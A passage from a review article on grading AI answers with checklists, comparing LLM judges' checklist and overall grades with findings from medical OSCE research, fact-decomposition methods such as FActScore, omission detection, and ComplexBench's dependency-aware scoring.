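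On the pairs, selective use brought a significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and list-writing method, well above the two or three expected by chance. It brought no significant improvement for single answers in any combination. But the description of the tests omits how the threshold was chosen, and picking the best of five thresholds on the same pairs would overstate the benefit of selective use.

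The gains depended more on the judge than on the checklist. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with all six kinds of checklist, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges improved with none. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma-2-9B improved and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did not. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

On LLMBar, grading without a list was the worst option for six of the eight judges. On InFoBench, using the lists from the plain prompt was the worst option for four of the eight, worse than using no list. This difference doesn't seem to be explained by InFoBench having more open-ended requests, which leave more room for taste, because Furuhashi and colleagues classified 88% of their LLMBar sample as open-ended, about the same share as for InFoBench.

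A more likely reason is that the LLMBar verdicts are clearer. The people who labelled LLMBar agreed on more than 90% of pairs, because one answer usually follows the request and the other departs from it. When a judge could go either way, a checklist can direct it to that departure. The InFoBench experts' overall grades were much less consistent, so even a real improvement in judging might not increase agreement with their average. InFoBench also supplied fewer than a third as many cases, which makes small gains harder to detect.

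Selective use also has a practical drawback, because the judge must grade an answer several times before we can tell whether its grades are consistent. Someone who already does this to reduce random error needs no extra grading, but for anyone else, using the checklist every time may take less work.

### Removing items one at a time

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried to find out which items help. They used their Qwen2.5-7B judge and began with whole lists. Let $g$ be the experts' average grade for an answer, $s_0$ the judge's average grade without a list and $s_L$ its average grade with list $L$. The effect of the list is

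$$\Delta_L = |g - s_0| - |g - s_L|$$

which is positive if the list brings the judge closer to the experts. They kept only the lists with large effects, which on InFoBench meant at least 1.5 points in either direction. They then removed each item $i$ in turn and had the judge grade the answer again:

$$\Delta_i = |g - s_L| - |g - s_{L \setminus i}|$$

An item counts as harmful if $\Delta_i$ is positive, meaning the judge came closer to the experts without it, and as helpful if $\Delta_i$ is negative.

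Suppose the experts gave a hotel questionnaire a 4, and the judge gave it 2.3 without a list and 3.9 with one. The list narrows the gap between the judge's grade and the experts' from 1.7 to 0.1, so its effect is 1.6 and it counts as helpful. If removing the item about staff lowers the judge's grade to 3.6, the gap grows to 0.4. $\Delta_i$ is then 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.3, so the item also counts as helpful.

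On InFoBench, all 56 items in the helpful lists were helpful, while 599 of the 1,472 items in the harmful lists (41%) were harmful. These figures are less informative than they look. In the questionnaire example, the judge's grade is already within 0.1 of the experts', so nearly any change moves it further away, whichever item is removed. With a harmful list, the judge's grade starts far from the experts', and random variation between gradings would bring it closer about half the time. So 41% is roughly what we would see if removing items had no effect.

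The test also misses items that overlap. If the hotel reviews lack a summary, removing one of the summary items leaves two others that penalise the same omission.

Furuhashi and colleagues also read 204 of the items that had seemed most harmful across both datasets, and judged 87% of them to be reasonable questions to ask about the answer. Most of these also resembled items that people had written. They take this as a sign that the human grades are inconsistent. That may be right, but the judge could also be at fault. A 7-billion-parameter model can answer a good item wrongly, or answer it correctly and then lower its final grade too much for a minor failure.

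They also compared 116 of InFoBench's human-written items with 158 generated ones. About 58% of the human-written items had a generated equivalent, and 66% of the generated items had a human-written one. For example, both lists for a recommendation letter asked whether it had about 250 words. The later benchmark RubricBench found less overlap. Items that only people had written tended to concern the format of the answer, while items that only the model had written often covered unstated requirements. A judge that faithfully follows a generated list may therefore agree less with experts, because of either what the list adds or what it omits.

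### The same checklist with and without splitting

In all these comparisons, the checklist both specifies what the judge should look for and makes it answer in small pieces. Malaquias comes closer to separating these two effects in Prosa, the benchmark of Brazilian users' conversations, by comparing two ways of using the checklist. In one, the judge reads the checklist as guidance and gives a single grade from 1 to 10. In the other, it answers yes or no to every item in one call, and the score is the share of items met.

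Three judges from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) graded 16 models' answers to 1,000 conversations using both methods. The main question was whether they would rank the models in the same order. Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are and is 1 when they are identical.

| Agreement between judges on 16 models | Overall grade after reading the checklist | Yes/no items, full lists | Yes/no items, filtered lists |
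|---|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Models with identical ranks, least similar pair of judges | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| Average gap between neighbouring models, in points | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |

Counting identical ranks exaggerates the difference, because a model that moves up three places also changes the ranks of the three it passes. The correlation was already very high with overall grades, but some of the disagreement was at the top, where it matters most. With overall grades, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first. All three ranked GPT-5.2 first with yes/no items. This would be expected if a judge's bias toward a certain kind of answer affects its general grades more than its answers to narrow questions.

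The results for the filtered lists deserve less weight because the filters relied on the same judges and models later used to measure agreement. Malaquias removed items that all 16 models passed or all failed, items whose verdicts changed when a judge repeated them, and items that the two best models failed but the worst one passed. This removed 4,512 of 12,920 items, and conversations with no items left were dropped too. The third filter also makes the overall ranking look more consistent, since it deletes items that contradict that ranking.

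The gaps between models widened mostly because of arithmetic, though the paper presents the change as a 47% gain in the benchmark's power to tell models apart. An item that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so deleting it spreads the scores out without revealing anything new about the models. If every deleted item had been one that all models passed or all models failed, the gaps would have grown by 54%.

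A more serious limitation is that all three judges used the same lists. GPT-5.2 wrote them after seeing three sample answers, including one of its own and one from Gemini 3 Pro. If the items favour the way GPT-5.2 answers questions, every judge that applies them correctly will also favour that way of answering, and the judges will agree. Malaquias leaves a comparison with human graders to future work. That comparison could well give different results, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the wording of checklists made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

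### When a checklist helps a judge

Prosa seems to conflict with Huynh and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o and Llama agreed more on overall grades (a tau of 0.752) than on separately graded items (0.674). The most likely explanation is that the two studies compared different things. Huynh and colleagues looked at single answers, where one wrong verdict on a short list can change the order and ties between yes/no verdicts lower tau. Prosa ranked models by their averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancelled out, leaving each judge's consistent bias towards some models. Grading items separately seems to reduce that bias, which would make checklists more useful for comparing models across a benchmark than for grading one answer.

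The results of Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that a checklist helps some judges choose between two answers when they are undecided and one answer misses a requirement. For example, if only one of two sets of hotel reviews has a summary, a checklist item about the summary may settle the choice. The checklist doesn't help when both sets meet every requirement and one is simply better written.

Two studies compared judges' grades with experts' overall grades, and neither found that checklists reliably brought the two closer. Someone who only wants to predict an expert's overall grade may as well ask a judge for an overall grade, which takes one call. This counts against checklists only if the experts' overall grades are worth predicting, and on InFoBench's easy requests, one expert's grades barely predicted another's.

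## Clinical examinations: checklists and expert ratings of doctors

It is easier in medicine to test whether an expert's overall grade is worth predicting. Medical schools have compared checklists with overall grades for decades, and they can check both against measures outside the grading, such as how long a doctor has trained or how well a practice operation turned out.

Most of this research uses the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed in the 1970s. Candidates rotate through timed stations with different tasks. They might question a simulated patient (someone trained to present the same case to every candidate) at one station and stitch a wound on a model at the next. An examiner watches and ticks off actions on a checklist or rates the performance as a whole, and often does both.

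Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, describe a typical example, the final examination at a medical school in Rwanda. The 36 students went through 15 stations of 12 minutes each. The examiner at each station filled in a checklist worth 20 marks and then rated the student as pass, borderline or fail. The software hid the checklist total so it could not influence that rating.

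Medical educators call the second method a global rating. Some global ratings are a single overall grade, but many forms have several broad scales, each with more than two levels. So medical studies often compare many narrow yes/no items with a few broad scales, a smaller contrast than the one in InFoBench.

### Surgeons, students and two kinds of form

Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgical residents, doctors in their first to sixth year of specialist training. Each resident performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist for that operation and then a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating.

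The first comparison was of reliability between stations, meaning how far the residents who did well at one station also did well at the others. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the stations agree more closely, was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the global ratings given alone. A standard formula shows what that gap means in practice. If an examination has reliability $\rho$, one with $n$ times as many similar stations should have

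$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

By this formula, the checklist examination would need about 12 stations to match the 0.85 that global ratings alone achieved with eight.

The second comparison concerned validity. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The surgeons evidently noticed something relevant that the checklists missed. They may also have recognised some of the senior residents, which could more easily raise an overall rating than change a record of whether someone tied a knot. But the pattern was very similar when Regehr and colleagues used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations, so recognition of senior residents is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

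Global ratings showed no such advantage among less advanced candidates. *The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996) reports on 96 medical students at the end of their pre-clinical studies. Examiners scored 39 with detailed checklists and the other 57 with a single global rating per station, so no examiner based a global rating on a checklist they had just completed. The two formats were equally reliable between examiners and between stations, and they correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test. Perhaps beginners differ mainly in whether they carry out the right steps.

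### Why experienced doctors can lose points

Checklists may measure skill less well as candidates become more expert. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each person interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes, and an examiner scored the interviews with a yes/no checklist and a global rating. The practising physicians got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

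The usual explanation is that experts need fewer steps. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions for a patient with low mood. A student who has memorised the routine asks 17 of them and scores 85%, whether or not they understand the replies. An experienced physician suspects a thyroid problem after the first few answers, pursues it with questions not on the list, and scores 55% because they ask only 11 of the 20.

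The physicians were not necessarily right to skip the other questions. Participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the only evidence that the physicians performed better is the examiners' impressions and the assumption that experience brings skill. Some routine questions also matter even when the diagnosis seems obvious, and a doctor who fails to ask a depressed patient about suicidal thoughts should lose the point.

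According to Wood and Pugh, the finding that rating scales measure increasing expertise better than checklists became almost a doctrine. They tested it again in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?* (2019), analysing 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Only one station showed ratings rising with training while checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations.

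This is good evidence that the result from two psychiatric interviews does not hold for clinical examinations in general, but weaker evidence about experts. The remaining 13 stations fit neither description, and even the most senior candidates were still in training. Fourth-year residents may still have followed routines that the practising physicians in the earlier study had dropped.

### Shorter lists and unequal marks

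Examiners can also respond to the problem by changing the checklist. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with six simulated-patient cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that helped to decide between competing diagnoses, and the researchers compared 155 final-year students' scores on the full and shortened lists.

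With the shorter lists, the internal consistency of the scores rose from 0.80 to 0.92, even though shorter tests are normally less reliable. The simulated patients also recorded the shorter lists more accurately, with a kappa of 0.84 versus 0.75, and the items better separated strong students from weak ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform the thoroughness items without thinking, and so these items add variation unrelated to clinical reasoning. However, a broader measure of how well the scores generalise rose only from 0.504 to 0.533, so the shorter lists did much less to make a student's result dependable across cases.

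Another option is to keep the routine items but give them fewer marks. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, rescored a final-year examination of 250 to 270 candidates, giving each item 0 or 1 instead of weighted marks. This changed whether eight candidates (3%) had to sit a further 12 stations. Homer and colleagues estimate that this is about 30% of the candidates near the pass mark, assuming that a tenth of all candidates are near it.

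The weighted scores also followed the examiners' overall grades more closely. This fits Huynh and colleagues' suggestion that equal weights make checklist scores agree less with overall grades. But the simple scheme removed partial credit as well as weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

The main US licensing examination dropped its history-taking checklist because of concerns that it distinguished poorly between candidates, according to Pell and colleagues (2015), who studied disparities between checklist scores and global grades.

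### Forty-five studies together

Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, collected 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees in all, that had used both formats to measure the same skill. The global rating forms averaged six scales and the checklists 19 items. Where enough studies reported a figure, the review pooled the results:

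| Pooled reliability (95% confidence interval) | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.78 (0.71 to 0.83) | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.85) |
| Between items on the same form | 0.92 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.66 (0 to 0.84) |
| Between stations | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.85) | 0.69 (0.56 to 0.77) |

The first row shows that examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or ratings. This contradicts the belief that checklists are far more objective, as well as the belief, common among their critics, that checklists only look objective.

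The second row is less informative than it looks, because the checklist figure comes from only four studies and its interval runs from 0 to 0.84. High consistency between items isn't always good either, since a halo effect can produce it. If a checklist covers both hand-washing and the choice of stitch, those items should vary separately.

In the third row, global ratings have a more meaningful advantage, but part of it may come from using the same form at every station. Nearly all the studies with several stations did this, while their checklists changed with the task.

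Both formats usually separated junior from senior trainees about equally well, and when one did better, it was usually the global rating. Scores from the two formats had a pooled correlation of 0.76, but the same examiner filled in both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, which probably raised that figure. But in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014), the correlation was only 0.19 across 144 assessments, and the checklist was the least reliable of the formats tested.

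In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, a review for a medical education podcast, Sherbino points out that the work excluded studies with simulated patients and that nearly all the tasks were technical. The work therefore provides little evidence about patient interviews, where Hodges and colleagues found that experienced physicians lost points.

More recent work hasn't settled how checklists compare with expert ratings. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* (Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 studies from dental education and found that both formats remain the most common scoring tools, but it did not pool direct comparisons of the two. One of the reviewed studies estimated that an examination needs about 12 stations to rank candidates reliably and 17 to decide who passes. With too few stations, results can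 be unreliable under either format. An earlier review, *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011), found an average reliability across stations of only 0.66.

The Rwandan examination is weak evidence for global ratings. Total scores from the two methods correlated at 0.924, yet examiners using global ratings failed students six times at individual stations, while Ibrahim and colleagues report that no student failed any station by checklist. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own figures. At one station the checklist scores averaged 73.3% with a standard deviation of 10.7, and if they were roughly normally distributed, about seven of the 36 students should have fallen below the 64.4% pass mark. There is also no independent evidence that the students whom examiners failed were less competent.

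### What examiners value in checklists

Besides citing reliability, people who favour checklists argue that a school may be able to use less experienced examiners and train them for less time, because an examiner who rarely performs a procedure can still follow a list of its steps. Ilgen and colleagues think this plausible but say it needs more study. In Rwanda, the examiners had six hours of training even with checklists, including an hour in which those assigned to the same station agreed on how to score the items.

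Checklists also give specific feedback. A trainee who learns that they forgot to check for allergies knows what to do next time, but they would learn very little from a score of 3 out of 5. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, makes this argument for a checklist that reports separate scores for different views and technical skills. The checklist was also more reliable than the global rating in that study, although its items were scored on a five-point scale rather than yes or no.

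The third argument for checklists is that schools must be able to defend their decisions. Someone who fails a final examination may appeal, and a record of omitted actions is easier to defend than an examiner's impression. A checklist also protects candidates against an examiner with unusual tastes. But choosing the actions takes judgment too, as Ilgen and colleagues stress, so some of the subjectivity moves to an earlier stage that the candidate doesn't see. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* (2024) raises another concern, that a candidate can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass.

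### From examining doctors to grading text

The penalty for skipping routine steps applies to written answers mainly when a checklist contains unstated requirements. If a user asks for ten hotel reviews and gets seven, the writer's expertise doesn't excuse the omission. But suppose a hotel owner supplies some figures and asks why bookings have fallen, and the checklist names twelve possible causes. An answer that mentions all twelve gets full marks. An answer that uses the figures to show that the fall began when the booking page changed, and explains only that, scores one out of twelve, although the owner would probably find it more useful.

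The analogy is weaker for stated requirements, because an OSCE checklist mostly records the steps a candidate takes to reach a result. A physician can skip a question and still reach the right diagnosis, but an answer that leaves out a required summary fails that requirement. The closest medical equivalent to grading text is the evaluation of finished operations in the study by Regehr and colleagues, where global ratings also predicted better than checklists.

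Those ratings came from surgeons watching surgery, and Regehr and colleagues recommend global ratings only when experts give them. InFoBench's graders were specialists in language processing who assessed requests from many other fields, so they had less expertise in what they were grading. This may be one reason a checklist raised their agreement so much, while the clinicians in Ilgen and colleagues' review agreed with each other about equally well using checklists or global ratings.

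Language models can't be assumed to score as well as clinicians either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3 and ten faculty members scored 92 students' consultations with simulated patients, and agreement was moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement came from the faculty, who differed noticeably in how they marked. *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (2025) found poor agreement between ChatGPT-4 and physicians in most areas. The model gave higher marks for physical examination, but it had only transcripts and notes, while the physicians had watched the students on video.

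Every candidate at an OSCE station is scored on the same checklist, so after 250 candidates a school can see which items weak candidates pass as often as strong ones and rewrite those items before the next examination. Benchmark developers can do the same if enough models answer each request. Someone who writes a checklist for a single request and uses it on two answers has no such data and must rely on their own judgment about which items matter.

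## Detecting omissions: splitting the answer or splitting the standard

Checklist grading compares an answer with a list of what it should contain, so it is good at finding omissions. A judge can also break the answer itself into separate claims and check each one, which is good at finding false statements. Papers call both methods decomposition because both replace one large question with many small ones.

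### Why accurate answers can be incomplete

The best-known method of checking claims comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked language models for short biographies of 183 people. Annotators, starting from a model's draft, split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each. Other annotators then checked every fact against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$, the score is the share that the source supports:

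$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported}]$$

ChatGPT averaged 58.3% on the biographies it agreed to write. Splitting sentences into facts was useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on such a sentence would have been misleading. The score assumes that every fact counts equally, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps that assumption.

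A checklist splits the standard instead of the answer, so the share of items met measures coverage of the standard. If a model leaves out something the checklist requires, coverage falls because the checklist stays the same. FActScore can rise, because it measures the share of the answer's own facts that are supported, and an omission shortens that list. A biography with 15 supported facts out of 20 scores 75%, but if the model cuts it to five of the supported facts, it scores 100%.

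Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. The biography accurately describes her parents and her exclusion from the line of succession, then stops without explaining how she got back into it. They also found that Vicuna and Alpaca, two families of small models, scored very similarly at the same size, although Vicuna's biographies contained about three times as many facts. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate next to the score.

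Coverage has the opposite weakness, because an answer can meet every requirement and still contain any number of falsehoods. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) therefore measured both coverage and the share of claims supported by a reference answer, using 224 legal questions. A legal editor wrote each reference answer, which marked the essential information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median coverage of that information was close to 100%, but in the median answer the reference supported only about 42% of its claims. Some of the unsupported claims may have been correct, since several precedents can often support the same legal point. A single grade from 0 to 4 ranked Gemini first among five models but did not show the gap between the two measures.

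The combined score correlated with experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for the single grade. That gap probably overstates the benefit of splitting, because the experts had also judged coverage and accuracy separately, and Yu and colleagues used the same formula to combine the experts' verdicts and the judge's.

### Four designs and one incomplete answer

An experiment first published in March 2026 and revised that September compared the two kinds of splitting. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one design, the judge split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered each. A third design combined these. In a fourth, the judge considered correctness and completeness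 and gave an overall verdict without listing claims. Each design used a single call to the judge.

The questions came from three existing datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose answers need several parts, and QAMPARI has questions with a list of correct answers. The experiment used 200 questions from each, with two candidate answers per question, for a total of 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference. The other was a false answer for TruthfulQA, and only the first half of the expected parts or list for ASQA and QAMPARI.

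One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, work on the bridge began on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The incomplete candidate gives only the 1923 date.

A judge that splits the candidate finds one claim, that construction started on 28 July 1923, and the reference supports it, so the score is one out of one. If the judge splits the reference instead, it finds two claims, one for the bridge and one for the arch, and the candidate covers only one of them. As this would suggest, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "supported" when it split the candidate and "partially supported" when it split the reference. Its overall verdict was also "partially supported", because it noticed the missing date without making a list.

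The same pattern held across ASQA. Every design labelled at least 94% of the complete answers correctly, so nearly all the differences between designs came from the incomplete ones.

| Incomplete ASQA answers labelled correctly | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Overall verdict | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Splitting both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
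| Splitting the reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

Over all 400 rows, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than an overall verdict. (That range includes a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used only those two designs.) Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than an overall verdict and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Splitting both was worse than splitting the reference alone, perhaps because a list of well-supported claims makes an answer look better than it is.

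On QAMPARI, splitting the answer was again the weakest design. The overall verdict already caught at least 98.5% of the answers that gave only half the list, so splitting the reference could add almost nothing, and it used 63% to 69% more tokens. A list missing half its items is presumably easier to recognise as incomplete than an answer that gives one correct date but omits a second.

The order changed on TruthfulQA, where the faulty answers contained something false. Splitting the answer caught 93% to 96% of them, compared with 87% to 94% for the overall verdict, and two of the four judges were significantly more accurate overall when they split the answer. For example, one candidate answer was that you have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference answer was that it depends on the country. Opus rated the claim "unsupported" when it checked the claim separately, but its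 overall verdict was "partially supported".

The comparison between splitting the answer and giving an overall verdict was not entirely fair, because the instructions for the overall verdict mentioned completeness and had a field for missing points, whereas those for splitting the answer had fields only for supported and unsupported claims. However, a smaller test with other wordings suggests that this does not fully explain the difference in results. With instructions to split the answer and focus on accuracy and completeness, Opus still got only 78% of ASQA rows right, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the overall verdict.

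### Whether the missing part mattered

Someone who asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge may be entirely satisfied with 28 July 1923. That candidate answer counts as incomplete only because the reference answer contains another date. Similarly, a QAMPARI question asks for "something" that the Iranian carmaker Saipa manufactured, and a candidate that lists two of its cars is labelled partial because the reference lists five.

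The study's author labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, judging whether each candidate was factually correct given the question and the reference. The author's labels matched the mechanical labels on every TruthfulQA and QAMPARI row but on only 11 of the 20 ASQA rows. All nine disagreements were over incomplete answers that the author considered fully supported. The ASQA result depends on the labels for incomplete answers, and the author rejected nine of the ten in the sample.

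With the author's labels, the ranking of the three main designs reversed for every judge. By the mechanical labels, Opus was right on 53 rows when it split the answer, 55 when it gave an overall verdict and 59 when it split the reference. By the author's labels, it was right on 54, 52 and 50. The new order is weak evidence about which design is better, because splitting the answer and giving an overall verdict differed by only one or two rows and a single person did the labelling. It is stronger evidence that the ASQA result depends on a strict definition of completeness. The author labelled for factual correctness, which splitting the answer also measures, so that design could be expected to do best.

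The main test was also easy for the judge that split the reference, because every complete answer copied the reference word for word. This judge never had to decide whether a differently worded or more selective answer was good enough. A side test used two Claude models' answers to 50 ASQA questions. The judge that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of their full answers as supported, while the judge that gave an overall verdict accepted 30% to 74%. Nobody had checked whether those answers covered the references, so some rejections may have been right by the strict standard. But from the user's point of view, it is a false fail to reject an answer for omitting reference details that the question never asked for. A checklist limited to stated requirements largely avoids this problem.

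### Why this is not a verdict on checklists

In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite the experiment's first version as evidence that overall judges with detailed instructions beat atomic ones when completeness matters, explaining that splitting can make omissions harder to notice. This fairly describes that version, which compared an overall verdict only with splitting the answer. But the survey also uses "atomic" for yes/no requirements taken from a task, so readers could easily take the finding as evidence against checklists. The September revision, which appeared after the survey, added the design that most resembles a checklist. On ASQA, that design beat the overall verdict with all three judges that used it.

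The first version also included a warning that its results did not show atomic evaluation to be worse in general. The judges it tested did the splitting and checking in one call, which is a weaker procedure than checking each fact separately.

Other comparisons give mixed results. On instruction following, Huynh and colleagues found that judges' overall grades matched experts better than checklists did. *SESSE* (2026) describes a judge that answers sub-questions derived from its own past errors. For capable judges, this method's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench did not differ significantly from that of an overall verdict. It needed about 282 calls per example but gave more information about what was wrong. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were more accurate when they examined single steps or passages than when they graded the whole report or record. Splitting the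 answer this way makes sense for errors located in a particular passage, but an omission has no such location.

### Omissions when there is no reference

Most people who want to grade an answer have no reference to split. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in clinical notes that software drafts from a recorded consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error, either a fact removed from the note or a fact added or altered. The judge saw the transcript and one note at a time, and had to score the note with the error below the one without it. With chance at 0.5, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

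Asking a judge about completeness is not enough to make it detect omissions reliably. When the instructions don't mention completeness, a judge can be extremely lenient. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge given such instructions passed every report with a missed finding. But Fox and colleagues found that changing the wording, changing the criteria or taking several votes mostly made judges flag more or fewer notes, without making them much better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. Their explanation is that "is anything missing?" gives a judge no text to examine.

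The judge caught more omissions when it first wrote a checklist of the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most omissions. About a third of the improvement came from having the list and the rest from giving a separate yes/no verdict on each fact, which suggests that a checklist does more than remind a judge what to look for.

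A fact missing from a clinical note is not always a fault, because a good note leaves some things out. Two models that rated the importance of the same facts without written guidance had a kappa of only 0.177. With written guidance, a different pair of models reached 0.662 on a larger set of facts.

A list can have gaps too, and a judge that follows it will miss the same things every time. Asking another model to review the list may not help much. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers after researchers had removed two valid entries or added two wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 71% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 37.5% but also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already complete.

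People may also have trouble noticing omissions. When experts reviewed the 979 criteria that a model had drawn from the legal reference answers, they reworded 12% of them but added only 2%. The lists may have been nearly complete, or the experts may have found it easier to correct an existing criterion than to think of a missing one.

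## ComplexBench and CFBench: requirements that depend on each other or differ in importance

Suppose a company gives a model this instruction for answering emails: "If the customer wants a refund, apologise and send the form; otherwise thank them and offer a discount." A flat checklist made from it would require an apology, the form, thanks and a discount, but no good reply includes all four.

| Reply to a customer who wants a refund | Flat list | Refund items only |
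|---|---|---|
| Apologises and sends the form | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Thanks them and offers a discount | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Does all four things | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

On the flat list, the right reply scores the same as the wrong one, and a confused reply scores higher than both. A perfect assistant would never get more than 50%. If the person writing the list reads the customer's email first and keeps only the refund items, the right reply gets 2 of 2. The confused reply still gets full marks, so the list also needs an item requiring that the reply not offer a discount.

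Putting the condition inside each item, as in "If the customer wants a refund, does the reply apologise?", helps less. Under EnterpriseRAG's rule, a conditional requirement counts as met when its condition doesn't arise. The perfect reply would then get 4 of 4, but the wrong reply would still get 2 of 4 for the two items that didn't apply.

### Conditions and sequences in ComplexBench

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench to test requests like this one. An instruction may have a single requirement, or several that apply at once, which they call And. In a Chain, the model does several tasks in order, such as saying when the Mona Lisa was painted, then describing its background, then its impact. In a Selection, a condition decides which task applies. These structures can be nested, so one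 branch of a Selection may contain another condition.

To see how common such instructions are, Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday instructions and 300 professional ones from a chat service with over a million daily users. The everyday ones were fairly simple, while the professional ones included more conditions and nesting. So a flat list may be good enough for most casual requests.

ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no items. The instructions include 475 that use only And, 240 with a Chain, 350 with a Selection, and 85 with both. Twelve college students annotated the data, mainly in Chinese, and the researchers later translated it into English. At first, the annotators made the first branch correct in about 70% of the instructions with two branches, which would have favoured a model that always took it. They therefore added versions with different conditions so that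 each position was correct equally often.

The annotators wrote one item for each requirement and one for each Chain or Selection, and noted which items depended on others. The refund request would have three items: whether the reply follows the refund branch, whether it apologises and whether it sends the form. The second and third depend on the first. If $r_{ij}$ is the verdict on item $j$ of request $i$, and $D(j)$ is the set of items it depends on, the adjusted verdict is

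$$r'_{ij} = r_{ij}\prod_{k \in D(j)} r_{ik}$$

So if any item in $D(j)$ gets a no, item $j$ also counts as a no. The final score is DRFR, the pooled share of items met, calculated from the adjusted verdicts.

In one of the paper's examples, a model must write song lyrics about tourism in Beijing, inside double quotation marks, and then two comments of around 20 words each that strongly praise the song. Three checklist items cover the lyrics and three cover the comments. Suppose the model writes a travel advertisement instead of a song, followed by two enthusiastic comments of the right length. A judge that checks each item separately might pass the comments for their enthusiasm and length, giving 2 of 6. But all three comment items depend on the model having written lyrics, so they fail too, and the adjusted score is 0 of 6. That seems right, since the comments are useless without the song.

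Scores depend heavily on which dependencies the annotators record. Under the paper's general rule, every item for a later task in a Chain depends on the items for the task before it. In the Beijing example, however, the comments depend only on whether the lyrics exist, so an answer whose lyrics are fine except for missing quotation marks gets 5 of 6. Had the annotators applied the general rule literally, the answer would also have lost the points for the comments and scored 2 of 6. The problem is worse in the Mona Lisa request, where an answer that omits the year but describes the painting's impact well would get nothing for the later parts, even though a reader could use them.

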